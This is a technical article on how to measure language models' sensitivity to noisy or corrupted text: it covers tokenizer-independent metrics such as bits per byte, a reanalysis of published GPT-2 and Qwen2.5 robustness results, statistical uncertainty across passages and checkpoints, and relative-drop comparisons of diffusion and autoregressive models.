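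$$\frac{L}{B\ln 2}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{L}{N\ln 2}$$

The left side is bits per byte, and the right side is tokens per byte times bits per token. When a tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same text, the lower token count offsets the greater loss on each token. On the clean passage, model A uses 0.25 tokens per byte at 4.62 bits per token, and model B uses 0.20 at 5.77. Both come to 1.15 bits per byte, and on the corrupted passage both come to 2.31.

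Biderman and colleagues present bits per byte as a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Their evaluation library, lm-eval, reports it along with two related measures. Byte-level perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats per byte. In the example, it rises from 2.2 to 5.0. Word-level perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats per word. If the passage has 180 words, it rises from 85 to about 7,250.

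Word counts are less reliable under corruption, because a typo generator that adds or deletes spaces changes the number of words. Some corruptions also change the byte count. A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one takes two bytes instead of one, so swapping 100 letters lengthens a 1,000-byte passage to 1,100 bytes. A loss of 1,600 nats on the corrupted passage would then be 1.45 nats per byte instead of 1.6, which understates the damage. Dividing both the clean and corrupted losses by the length of the clean text avoids this.

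Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code. They write that normalizing by bytes only "partially addresses" differences in vocabulary and that fixing the vocabulary is preferable, so they trained six models on different data with one vocabulary for their own experiments. An evaluator comparing GPT-2 with Qwen2.5 can't fix the vocabulary, because the developers have already chosen the tokenizers. For such cases Magnusson and colleagues also use bits per byte, as the best available compromise.

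One of their reservations is that the numerator is usually computed from only the split that the tokenizer produces. A model could produce "raining" as "rain" and "ing", or as "ra", "in" and "ing", and the true probability of the word is the sum over all such splits. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements in which leaving out the other splits typically made a difference of less than 0.5%.

That reassurance may not hold for corrupted text. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that ignoring alternative tokenisations may hurt results on text unlike the training data. If this omission is larger for misspelled words, it will add to the measured increase in loss, possibly more for one family than for the other.

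### Models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*. They argue that a metric independent of the tokenizer would give equal scores to models that have learned nothing, and show that bits per byte gives them different scores.

Their untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, 1/V. Its loss is ln V nats per token on any text, so its perplexity is V. In bits per byte, its score is

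$$\frac{N}{B}\times\log_2 V$$

As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises. The measurements by Stanić and colleagues show that these changes don't cancel. The last two columns below follow from their figures for bytes per token.

| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token, untrained | Bits per byte, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.84 | 11 | 3.87 |
| 4,096 | 3.21 | 12 | 3.74 |
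| 8,192 | 3.54 | 13 | 3.67 |
| 16,384 | 3.81 | 14 | 3.67 |
| 32,768 | 4.02 | 15 | 3.73 |
| 65,536 | 4.17 | 16 | 3.84 |
| 131,072 | 4.25 | 17 | 4.00 |

Schaeffer and Koyejo traced the same curve in finer steps. They trained one byte-pair tokenizer on 10 GB of English web text and counted the tokens in another 1 GB at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. With 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, an untrained model has a loss of exactly 8 bits per byte. The untrained loss falls to a minimum of 3.24 at a vocabulary of about 24,000 and rises to 3.93 at a million.

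The location of the minimum depends on the text. It was about 8,000 tokens for program code, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and Chinese had no minimum in the range tested. The algorithm also matters. At a vocabulary of 200,000, a standard tokenizer and one that can merge several words into a single token differed by 0.88 bits per byte, again with untrained models.

A trained tokenizer has already learned something from its training data. Byte-pair encoding turns common strings into single tokens, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over tokens gives common strings more probability than rare ones. A tokenizer that cuts text into fixed-length blocks of bytes learns nothing from data, and Schaeffer and Koyejo note that untrained models using such tokenizers all have a loss of exactly 8 bits per byte.

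### Three properties that no metric can combine

Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to list three properties that anyone would want in a metric:

1. With the tokenizer fixed, the true distribution of the text gets a better expected score than any other prediction.
2. Two models with identical predictions for every text score equally, even if they use different tokens.
3. Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

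They prove that no metric has all three. A toy language with two letters, a and b, in which every text is two letters long, illustrates the proof. One tokenizer has a token for each letter, so its untrained model gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 1/4. The other also has a token for "aa" and always uses it for that text. Its untrained model gives each of its three tokens a probability of 1/3, so "aa" gets 1/3 and each of the other texts gets 1/9. When the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, "aa" gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6.

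If all four texts are equally common, the first untrained model is exactly right and needs 2 bits per text. A new model on the first tokenizer can copy the second untrained model's predictions by giving a first "a" a probability of 2/3, a second "a" after it a probability of 3/4, and so on. This copy needs 2.19 bits per text on average.

The first property requires the copy to score worse than the first untrained model, because the copy's predictions are wrong and the two models share a tokenizer. The second property requires the copy to score the same as the second untrained model, because their predictions are identical. So the second untrained model must score worse than the first, which violates the third property.

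The argument holds for any two tokenizers that preserve the text exactly and whose untrained models make different predictions. The only other requirement is that some model using the first tokenizer can reproduce the predictions of a model using the second. This is always possible in principle, but a network of a given size may not be able to do it.

Nats per token have only the first property. They lack the second because the two models with identical predictions got different scores, and they lack the third because untrained models score ln V, which depends on the vocabulary size V. Bits per byte have the first two properties but not the third.

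The second property is essential for comparing the robustness of whole families. Without it, a metric can show a difference in sensitivity between two models whose predictions never differ. Because bits per byte lacks the third property, it can't support the claim that one family's network is more robust to noise apart from its tokenizer. Part of each score comes from the tokenizer. Stanić and colleagues likewise note that a difference in their byte-normalized perplexity could come from the model or the tokenizer.

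This also reconciles the two positions on bits per byte. The number of bytes in a text is the same whichever tokenizer is used, which is the kind of independence Biderman and colleagues need. But untrained models with different tokenizers can still differ in bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo themselves accept it as a measure of how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text.

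### Subtracting a reference model

To make untrained models tie, an evaluator can subtract from each model's score the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer. The difference measures how far training has moved the model from that starting point. This keeps the first and third properties but gives up the second, which is a serious drawback for measuring robustness.

In the example with identical predictions, suppose both tokenizers have a vocabulary of 50,000, so that an untrained model loses 10.8 nats on every token. On the clean passage, the untrained models' losses are about 2.70 nats per byte for A and 2.16 for B, and the trained models are 1.90 and 1.36 below them. On the corrupted passage, both untrained models have a loss of 4.33, and both trained models are 2.73 below it. Measured by this gap, corruption improved A by 0.82 nats per byte and B by 1.36. The gap grew because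 the corrupted text contains more tokens, which raised the untrained models' loss more than the trained models' loss.

In the example, corruption also raises the loss of an untrained model, by 1.6 nats per byte with A's tokenizer and 2.2 with B's. Typos break up strings that a tokenizer would otherwise encode as single tokens, so some of a family's sensitivity to corruption is present before training. To show how much, an evaluator can report the untrained model's loss increase next to the trained model's, without subtracting it.

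A more common reference is a unigram model, which gives each token its overall frequency in a corpus and ignores context. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, proposed dividing a model's perplexity by the unigram model's. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) turned this into a loss for choosing vocabulary sizes:

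$$\mathcal{L}_u=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(w_i\mid w_{<i})}{p(w_i)}$$

The paper calls this loss "vocabulary-insensitive" and supports it with its close correlation with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrote it as

$$\mathcal{L}_u=\frac{B}{N}\times\left[\text{loss per byte of the model}-\text{loss per byte of the unigram model}\right]$$

The factor B/N, bytes per token, caused the original problem. Suppose that the unigram model's total loss on the 1,000-byte passage is 1,750 nats clean and 3,200 corrupted under both tokenizers. The unigram-normalized loss then falls from −3.8 to −4.0 for A and rises from −4.75 to −4.0 for B. A appears to improve slightly under corruption and B appears to get worse, although their predictions are the same.

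The evidence for the correlation is also weaker than it looks. The correlation was 0.989 across all the trained models in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, but these ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters, and larger models do better on any metric. Within a single size, Schaeffer and Koyejo found correlations between −0.61 and +0.48. After they removed the differences between sizes, the overall correlation was 0.057. Roh and colleagues' arguments for their metric concern word-level vocabularies, where the number of tokens in a text doesn't change, but typos do change it.

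### Which text to score

Bits per byte puts two families on one scale, but it doesn't determine which bytes to score. Many studies score the corrupted text itself, as Chan and colleagues did with GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. Even an ideal predictor would do worse on that text. Writing H for the average loss of an ideal predictor,

$$H(\text{corrupted})=H(\text{clean})+H(\text{noise})-H(\text{clean}\mid\text{corrupted})$$

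The second term measures how unpredictable the noise is given the clean text, and the last term measures how uncertain the original remains given only the corrupted text. If each letter has a 10% chance of turning into one of the other 25, the noise adds 0.93 bits per letter minus that remaining uncertainty. By comparison, the clean passage in the example had a loss of only 1.15 bits per byte.

The loss from predicting the noise itself would cancel out of a comparison if it were the same for both families, but it probably differs. A model trained on text with many typos will give typos more probability and so have a lower loss on them. That is useful for compressing messy text, but it is a different skill from understanding a sentence despite its typos.

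Random-token noise adds a difference in loss between model families that is unrelated to skill. The lowest possible average loss on a random token rises with vocabulary size, and tripling the vocabulary (roughly the step from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5) raises it by ln 3, or 1.1 nats. At a 30% noise rate, this alone raises the loss by about a third of a nat per token.

The alternative is to corrupt only the context and score a clean continuation after it. Biderman and colleagues describe the calculation for a context x and a target string y. The evaluator joins the two, runs the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens only:

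$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})$$

Running this twice, with the clean context x and the corrupted context x̃, gives the sensitivity as

$$\frac{\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid \tilde{x})}{\text{bytes in }y}$$

Neither run's loss includes predicting the noise, because both runs score the same text. They also score the same number of tokens, as long as the tokenizer splits the continuation identically each time.

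Comparing families still requires dividing the loss by the number of bytes. Suppose models A and B both have a total loss of 160 nats on a 200-byte continuation after the clean context and 220 nats after the corrupted one. If A splits the continuation into 50 tokens and B into 40, the loss increases by 1.2 nats per token for A and 1.5 for B, but by 0.3 nats per byte for both.

Loss on the continuation is the better measure of how much corrupted input harms a model's predictions. Loss on the corrupted text is the right measure when the goal is to predict that text, as in compression. Results from one method don't apply to the other.

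Each word of the continuation adds clean text to the context, so the damage usually matters less for later words. A longer continuation therefore shows a smaller average effect, and both families should be scored on the same continuation. An evaluator can also score the continuation with no context, adapting an option in lm-eval that compares an answer's probability with and without the question. Suppose the loss on the continuation is 240 nats with no context, and that the clean context lowers it by 80 nats and the corrupted context by 20. Corruption then removed three quarters of the context's benefit. This comparison guards against calling a model robust merely because it made little use of the context.

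For multiple-choice questions, the loss on the correct answer has two parts, even when the continuation is clean. Schaeffer and Koyejo split it into the negative log probability of giving any listed option and the negative log probability of picking the correct one among them. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.02 and the three others have 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The total is 0.04, so the first part is 4.6 bits and the second is 1 bit. If typos in the question cut all four probabilities to a quarter, the first part rises by 2 bits, the second doesn't change, and the model still picks the same answer.

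Differences between tokenizers also fall mostly in the first part. The two researchers scored 49 released models, from two sets that each varied the tokenizer, under 16 combinations of model set, benchmark and answer format. In all 16, the first part accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the second. An evaluator who cares about correct answers should therefore report the change in the second part, or the accuracy.

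### Putting two families on the same text

Both families have to receive the same corrupted strings, so the evaluator should corrupt the raw text before tokenization, save it and feed the saved files to every model. If random-token noise is drawn from each family's own vocabulary, the two families receive different texts. Drawing the tokens from one family's vocabulary and decoding them gives both families the same text, but it favors that family because its tokenizer can often represent each insertion as one token. Random words or characters from an independent list avoid the problem.

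Some tokenizers also alter text before splitting it, for example by merging repeated spaces. If only one family's tokenizer does this, a corruption that doubles spaces would disappear for that family but not for the other. Comparing the decoded tokens with the saved string will show the change.

Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing two strings separately and joining the results may not give the same tokens as tokenizing the joined string. If a typo in the last word of the context changes how the tokenizer splits the first word of the continuation, the scored bytes change. Leaving the last few words of the context clean and starting the continuation with the space before a new word will usually prevent this.

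Corruption can also make a passage too long for a model's context window. lm-eval divides long documents into chunks, and the first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because they have little or no text before them. A passage of 700 GPT-2 tokens fits in that model's window of 1,024, but if typos lengthen it by half, it reaches 1,050 tokens and needs a second chunk. A newer model with a longer window would still process the whole passage at once, so the split would make GPT-2 look more sensitive to typos. Choosing passages that still fit the smallest window after the heaviest corruption removes this effect.

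An evaluator who scores the corrupted text can still separate the damaged parts from the rest. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation of an open-source evaluation tool, describes a method in which each model tokenizes the same documents and the software assigns the token losses to the bytes they cover. An evaluator could then compare the two families on only the words that the corruption left intact. These words would serve as the clean continuation, with corrupted text before each of them. The method is less precise when a single token covers both damaged and undamaged bytes, so whole words are a safer unit than single letters.

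## Released models compared by subtraction: GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan and colleagues subtracted the clean gap to compare two released model families, and they published detailed enough numbers to test how much the result depends on that method. They used four sizes of GPT-2, which range from 117 million to 1.54 billion parameters according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues. They also used the two smallest of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran all six models on the same 300 passages, each at least 128 tokens long, at perturbation rates of 5%, 30% and 50%.

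### Raw and adjusted gaps

The baseline-adjusted difference at each rate p is GPT-2's rise in loss minus Qwen2.5's, with each family's loss averaged over its checkpoints and the passages. With 5% random tokens, GPT-2's loss is 0.438 nats higher than Qwen2.5's, but it was already 0.592 higher on clean text, so the adjusted difference is −0.154. This difference reaches −0.860 at 30% and −1.302 at 50%. With shuffling, the adjusted difference is positive at every rate. At 30%, shuffling raised GPT-2's loss by 0.299 nats more than Qwen2.5's.

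All entries are GPT-2 minus Qwen2.5, in nats per token. Adding 0.592 to each adjusted difference gives the raw gap between the families on corrupted text.

| Perturbation | Adjusted, 5% | Adjusted, 30% | Adjusted, 50% | Raw, 5% | Raw, 30% | Raw, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.052 | −0.695 | −0.962 | 0.644 | −0.103 | −0.370 |
| Typos | 0.096 | −0.519 | −0.822 | 0.688 | 0.073 | −0.230 |
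| Random tokens | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 | 0.438 | −0.268 | −0.710 |
| Random words | −0.053 | −0.135 | −0.236 | 0.539 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| Synonyms | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.070 | 0.572 | 0.550 | 0.522 |
| Shuffling | 0.108 | 0.299 | 0.263 | 0.700 | 0.891 | 0.855 |

GPT-2 starts from the higher loss, so Qwen2.5's interval contains GPT-2's only if the raw gap is zero or negative. By the containment rule, five of the 18 comparisons hold on every common scale: random tokens and random characters at 30% and 50%, and typos at 50%. Qwen2.5 is more sensitive in all five. Random tokens fail the test at 5%, and typos narrowly fail at 30%. Random words and synonyms fail at every rate.

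Shuffling can't pass the containment test, because GPT-2's loss interval starts higher than Qwen2.5's and so can't contain it. GPT-2 is still more sensitive to shuffling on any scale that steepens as loss rises, such as perplexity, but the order can reverse when the scale is average probability per token (the geometric mean). GPT-2's clean probability is e^−0.592, or 55%, of Qwen2.5's, so it can't fall by more than 55% of Qwen2.5's clean probability. Qwen2.5's probability falls by more than that once its loss rises by about 0.8 nats. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2's loss rose by 2.1 nats at 30% shuffling.

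The five comparisons that passed still require both families' losses to be on the same scale, which is doubtful for both per-token and per-character loss, though for different reasons.

### The minimum cost of a random token

Vocabulary size explains part of the result for random tokens. Chan and colleagues drew each replacement uniformly from the model's own vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, while Qwen2.5 has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the model's embedding table is somewhat larger than this vocabulary, but even a thousand extra entries would change the figures below by less than 0.01 nats.

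Suppose a model gives the V tokens in its vocabulary the probabilities q₁ to q_V. The average loss on a token drawn uniformly is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}\ln q_j\;\ge\;-\ln\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j}q_j\right)=\ln V$$

The inequality holds because the average of the logarithms of several numbers never exceeds the logarithm of the numbers' average. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. A model reaches this minimum only if it gives every token the same probability. The minimum is 10.82 nats for GPT-2 and 11.93 for Qwen2.5, a difference of 1.10.

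At rate p, the difference in minimums changes the gap by −1.10p. Replacing original tokens also removes a fraction p of the clean gap. The table shows the adjusted difference that would result if both families had exactly the minimum loss on each random token and predicted the other tokens as well as before.

| | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the difference in minimums | −0.055 | −0.331 | −0.552 |
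| From the erased share of the clean gap | −0.030 | −0.178 | −0.296 |
| Total | −0.085 | −0.509 | −0.848 |
| Reported adjusted difference | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 |

The two effects would produce 55% to 65% of the reported differences even if both families were equally robust to noise. Without the difference in minimums, the raw gap at 30% would be +0.06 instead of −0.268, and the comparison would no longer pass the containment rule. At 50%, the gap would be −0.16 and the comparison would still pass.

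The real effect of vocabulary size could be larger or smaller, because models' loss on random tokens is far above the minimum. If the smallest GPT-2 predicted the surviving tokens as well as before, its published losses would imply a loss of about 22 nats per random token at a 5% rate and 17 at 50%. Those figures include the loss that random tokens add to later predictions. The excess over the minimum is probably larger for Qwen2.5. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers built the tokenizer by adding common Chinese characters and words, and some from other languages, to an existing OpenAI vocabulary. A uniform draw can therefore put a Chinese word in an English encyclopedia article, where a good model would give it almost no probability.

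Another experiment in the study suggests that the reversal depends on how the replacements are chosen. The HotFlip attack uses the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each position to be changed, tries them and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Under this attack, GPT-2's average loss was 0.45 nats higher than Qwen2.5's with 5% of tokens replaced and 0.54 higher with 30% replaced. In a control that put random tokens at the same positions, the gap was 0.44 at 5% and −0.35 at 30%. Subtracting the clean gap from the 30% results leaves −0.06 for the attack and −0.94 for the control. Qwen2.5 is thus much more sensitive than GPT-2 to random draws from its own vocabulary, but only slightly more sensitive to tokens chosen by HotFlip.

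### When the loss falls as the damage grows

The smallest GPT-2's loss fell from 7.21 nats per token when 30% of characters were random to 6.73 when 50% were, but the extra noise did not make the text easier to handle. Chan and colleagues also had the models continue the clean and corrupted passages, and measured the share of the generated text that differed. For the smallest GPT-2, this output divergence rose from 0.88 at 30% noise to 0.93 at 50%.

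The loss can fall because it is an average over tokens, and noise creates more tokens. About 17% of five-letter words stay intact at a 30% noise rate, but only 3% do at 50%. Broken words split into short fragments, many of them single characters, and the loss on a single random character is limited. The replacements were digits, letters and common punctuation, a set of 62 to 94 symbols on an English keyboard. A model that assigned these symbols equal probability would lose 4.1 to 4.5 nats on each one. If every character became its own token, the loss per token on pure noise would therefore be only slightly higher than GPT-2's clean loss of 3.92. But a passage of 1,000 characters would have about 1,000 tokens instead of perhaps 250, so its total loss would be more than four times as high.

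The fall from 7.21 to 6.73 requires much less fragmentation than that. If the number of tokens grew by more than 7% between the two rates, the total loss on the passage rose.

The two tokenizers split words differently, so the adjusted differences for characters and typos partly measure fragmentation. For example, the Qwen tokenizer always splits numbers into single digits, whereas GPT-2's can encode a year such as 1945 as one token. If noise turns 1945 into 1x45, Qwen2.5 still has four tokens, but GPT-2 may go from one to three.

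GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 may split the same passages into different numbers of tokens, and token substitution doesn't change either count. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares tokenizers by multiplying each loss by tokens per byte. If GPT-2 needed about 3% more tokens than Qwen2.5, this conversion would cancel the raw gap of −0.268 at 30%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the clean gap doesn't make per-token losses comparable across tokenizers.

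Character noise changed GPT-2's behavior more than Qwen2.5's on two measures that don't score the damaged text, although the adjusted loss at 30% and 50% noise makes Qwen2.5 look more sensitive. The first measure, output divergence, starts at zero for every model, so there is no clean gap to subtract. Under random characters it was higher for GPT-2 than for Qwen2.5 by 0.043 at 5%, 0.048 at 30% and 0.032 at 50%, and typos gave similar figures. These differences are small, partly because values near 0.9 leave little room below the maximum of 1. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* used the second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare a model's next-token predictions after clean and corrupted text. It is 0 for identical predictions and at most 0.69. With 10% of characters random, it was 0.334 for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 0.285 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

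### Matching the sizes

The family averages also compare models of different sizes, since two of the four GPT-2 checkpoints are smaller than either Qwen2.5 model. The study reports each model's loss for the random tokens in the HotFlip control, which allows a closer match between individual models.

| Model | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117M) | 4.81 | 8.52 | 3.71 |
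| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 4.54 | 8.41 | 3.87 |
| GPT-2 Large (762M) | 4.38 | 8.35 | 3.97 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.54B) | 4.29 | 8.29 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 8.87 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 8.61 | 4.69 |

GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B are almost the same size. GPT-2 XL's loss is 0.37 higher at 5% corruption and 0.32 lower at 30%, so the gap changes by −0.69. The gap between the family averages in this table changes by −0.78, so matching the sizes removes only about an eighth of the change. Even that reduction may not be an effect of size, because changing the corruption method makes a similar difference. In the main experiment, where each token had an independent chance of replacement, the family gap changed by −0.71.

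The four GPT-2 models share a tokenizer and training data, so they can also be used to test additivity. The rise grows from 3.71 to 4.00 as the loss at 5% falls from 4.81 to 4.29, or about 0.56 nats of extra rise per nat of lower starting loss. If additivity held in nats and size didn't affect sensitivity, the rises would be equal. Replacing well-predicted tokens explains less than half of the slope. Extending the trend to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which starts 0.37 nats below GPT-2 XL, predicts an extra rise of about 0.21. The difference in minimum rise predicts another 0.28, since the rate increases by 25 points. Together they account for about 0.49 of the 0.69. This is a rough estimate from four models, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between the families doesn't come from their ability to cope with noise.

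Models matched on size still differ in training data. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of web text after removing all Wikipedia pages to avoid overlap with test sets. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, well over a thousand times as much text, which very probably included Wikipedia. The test passages here come from Wikipedia, so some of the gap in clean loss may come from Qwen2.5 having seen them in training.

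### Uncertainty from the choice of passages

Chan and colleagues give no uncertainty for the adjusted differences because it requires each model's losses on individual passages. Let A and B be the two families' average losses on passage i, and define

$$d_i=[A_i(p)-A_i(0)]-[B_i(p)-B_i(0)]$$

The adjusted difference is the mean of the 300 values of d, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √300. Published standard deviations for the four losses aren't enough to calculate this standard error, because it also depends on the correlations among the losses. For example, a passage full of rare names will be hard for both families, with or without typos, and this shared difficulty largely cancels within d. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly points out that the more two models answering the same questions agree on which ones are hard, the smaller the uncertainty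 in the difference between their scores.

Suppose each of the four losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across passages, which is between the smallest GPT-2's 0.38 on clean text and its 0.58 with 5% random tokens. If every pair of losses has the same correlation ρ, the variance of d is 4 × 0.5² × (1 − ρ), or 1 − ρ. With no correlation, the 95% margin is ±0.11, and only one of the six adjusted differences at 5%, the −0.154 for random tokens, is clearly different from zero. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin is ±0.05, and five of the six exceed it, two of them barely. Most of the differences at 30% and 50% exceed both margins.

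With the passage-level losses, an evaluator could run a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 300 passage numbers at random with replacement, so that some passages appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the adjusted difference on those passages, using the same list for all six models and for both the clean and corrupted text.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

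Using one list of passages for every model accounts for the passages' shared difficulty. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) pairs its methods in the same way. Because each passage has its own random corruption, resampling passages also captures some of the random variation in where the typos fell. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages because the standard error formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for questions such as how often containment holds. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) counted how often each model ranked first in 10,000 resamples, and the leading model did so in only 52% of them. Counting how often the raw gap falls below zero would similarly show how much weight to give a near miss like typos at 30%.

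The study also makes 18 comparisons, which raises the chance of a false finding. If there were no true differences and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The comparisons share models and passages, so the actual chance is probably lower. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, and three did afterward.

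### Six checkpoints and two families

More passages would narrow these intervals, but they would not show whether other GPT-2 or Qwen2.5 models behave the same way. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes the mistake of testing particular cases, calculating the uncertainty as if those were the only cases, and then generalizing to the whole population. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

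Chan and colleagues present the adjusted differences as point estimates for the tested checkpoints and do not claim statistical significance or an architectural cause. They say that the families' unequal sizes, tokenizers and training histories limit the comparison, and that explanations based on vocabulary size or on design features such as the attention mechanism remain untested. They also note that all the text came from WikiText-2, and conclude that the results don't support a single robustness ranking of the families.

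A claim about model families would need to treat checkpoints as the unit of analysis. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's BERT model 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They distinguish findings about one trained model from findings about the procedure that produced it. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples both the training runs and the test examples, so its confidence intervals reflect variation in both.

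That method is of little use here because two Qwen2.5 checkpoints allow only three different resamples: the smaller model twice, the larger one twice, or one of each. The checkpoints also differ in size by design, so they aren't repeated draws from one training procedure. A simple permutation test couldn't reach the usual 5% threshold either. In the table of per-model losses, loss rises more for both Qwen2.5 models than for any of the four GPT-2 models, which is the clearest separation possible. But there are 15 ways to label two of six models "Qwen", so random labeling would produce this result one time in 15, or 6.7%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that even with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

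The two smallest Qwen2.5 models may also be unrepresentative of their family. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* measured seven Qwen2.5 models, five of them instruction-tuned, under 10% character noise. Their divergences ranged from 0.266 to 0.363. GPT-2 XL, at 0.334, was more sensitive than four of them and less than three.

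## Released models compared by relative drop: diffusion and autoregressive models

Many evaluations of released models measure accuracy, and they often deal with a clean gap by division instead of subtraction. If A(p) is a model's accuracy at perturbation rate p, the relative drop is

$$R(p)=\frac{A(0)-A(p)}{A(0)}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both relative drops of 25%. Using the relative drop R to measure sensitivity assumes that equally sensitive models lose the same share of their clean score. This is the additivity assumption applied to the logarithm of accuracy, because ln A(0) − ln A(p) = −ln(1 − R). The containment rule therefore applies to conclusions based on the relative drop.

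### From image recognition to language models

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, devised an early measure of this kind for image classifiers. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. Their corruption error adds up a model's error rates over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the reference. Their relative corruption error first subtracts each network's own clean error:

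$$\text{Relative CE}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_s-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The denominator is AlexNet's rise in error on the same corruption, which keeps severe corruptions from dominating the average. A value above 100% means the model's error rose by more percentage points than AlexNet's.

ResNet-50, a newer network, had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its average corruption error was 76.7%, but its relative corruption error was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

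Dividing each network's drop in accuracy by its own clean accuracy could have led to a different conclusion. If fog raised AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 62.2%, ResNet-50 would have a corruption error of 78% and a relative corruption error of 105%, close to the published averages. AlexNet's accuracy would fall from 56.5% to 20%, a relative drop of 65%, and ResNet-50's would fall from 76.1% to 37.8%, a relative drop of 50%.

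*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought relative drop to language models as the "performance drop rate", which divides a model's drop in score by its clean score because clean scores vary so much between models and datasets. The researchers attacked the instruction in each prompt by searching for harmful typos, synonyms and added sentences. The average drop rate ranged from 8% for GPT-4 and Google's UL2 to 69% for Vicuna-13B. However, GPT-4 faced an easier test, because the researchers reused prompts they had optimized against ChatGPT. They also left out three of their nine models, which did poorly even on clean prompts.

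*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, a 2025 study of defenses against damaged instructions, still uses relative drop to compare models with and without a defense. The defense barely changes clean accuracy, so relative drop and drop in points will nearly always lead to the same conclusion. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), "accuracy drop" can mean an absolute or a percentage difference, so a "5% drop" from 0.60 could leave a model at 0.55 or 0.57.

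### Two diffusion models and their partners

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) uses the relative drop to compare autoregressive and diffusion language models. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and condition each token on the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with a response that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the context on both sides of each blank. That context might help it work around a typo, but the diffusion models in this study never blank out or revise the prompt, so a typo in the question stays there at every step.

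The researchers paired the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. The models in each pair are similar in size but were trained differently. According to *Dream 7B* (2025), Dream has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B, but its developers trained it on 580 billion tokens from open datasets, about 3% of the number used to train Qwen2.5.

The three tasks were TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K (grade-school math) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), with 200 questions each. The researchers applied five kinds of character noise at four rates and four kinds of word noise at three rates, for a total of 32 conditions. They corrupted the whole prompt, including the instructions and any answer options.

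In the table, the accuracies and relative drops are the published averages over the 32 conditions. The last two columns follow from the accuracies.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, clean → noisy | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.319 | 5.7 | 0.44 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.545 → 0.323 | 0.408 | 22.2 | 0.92 |
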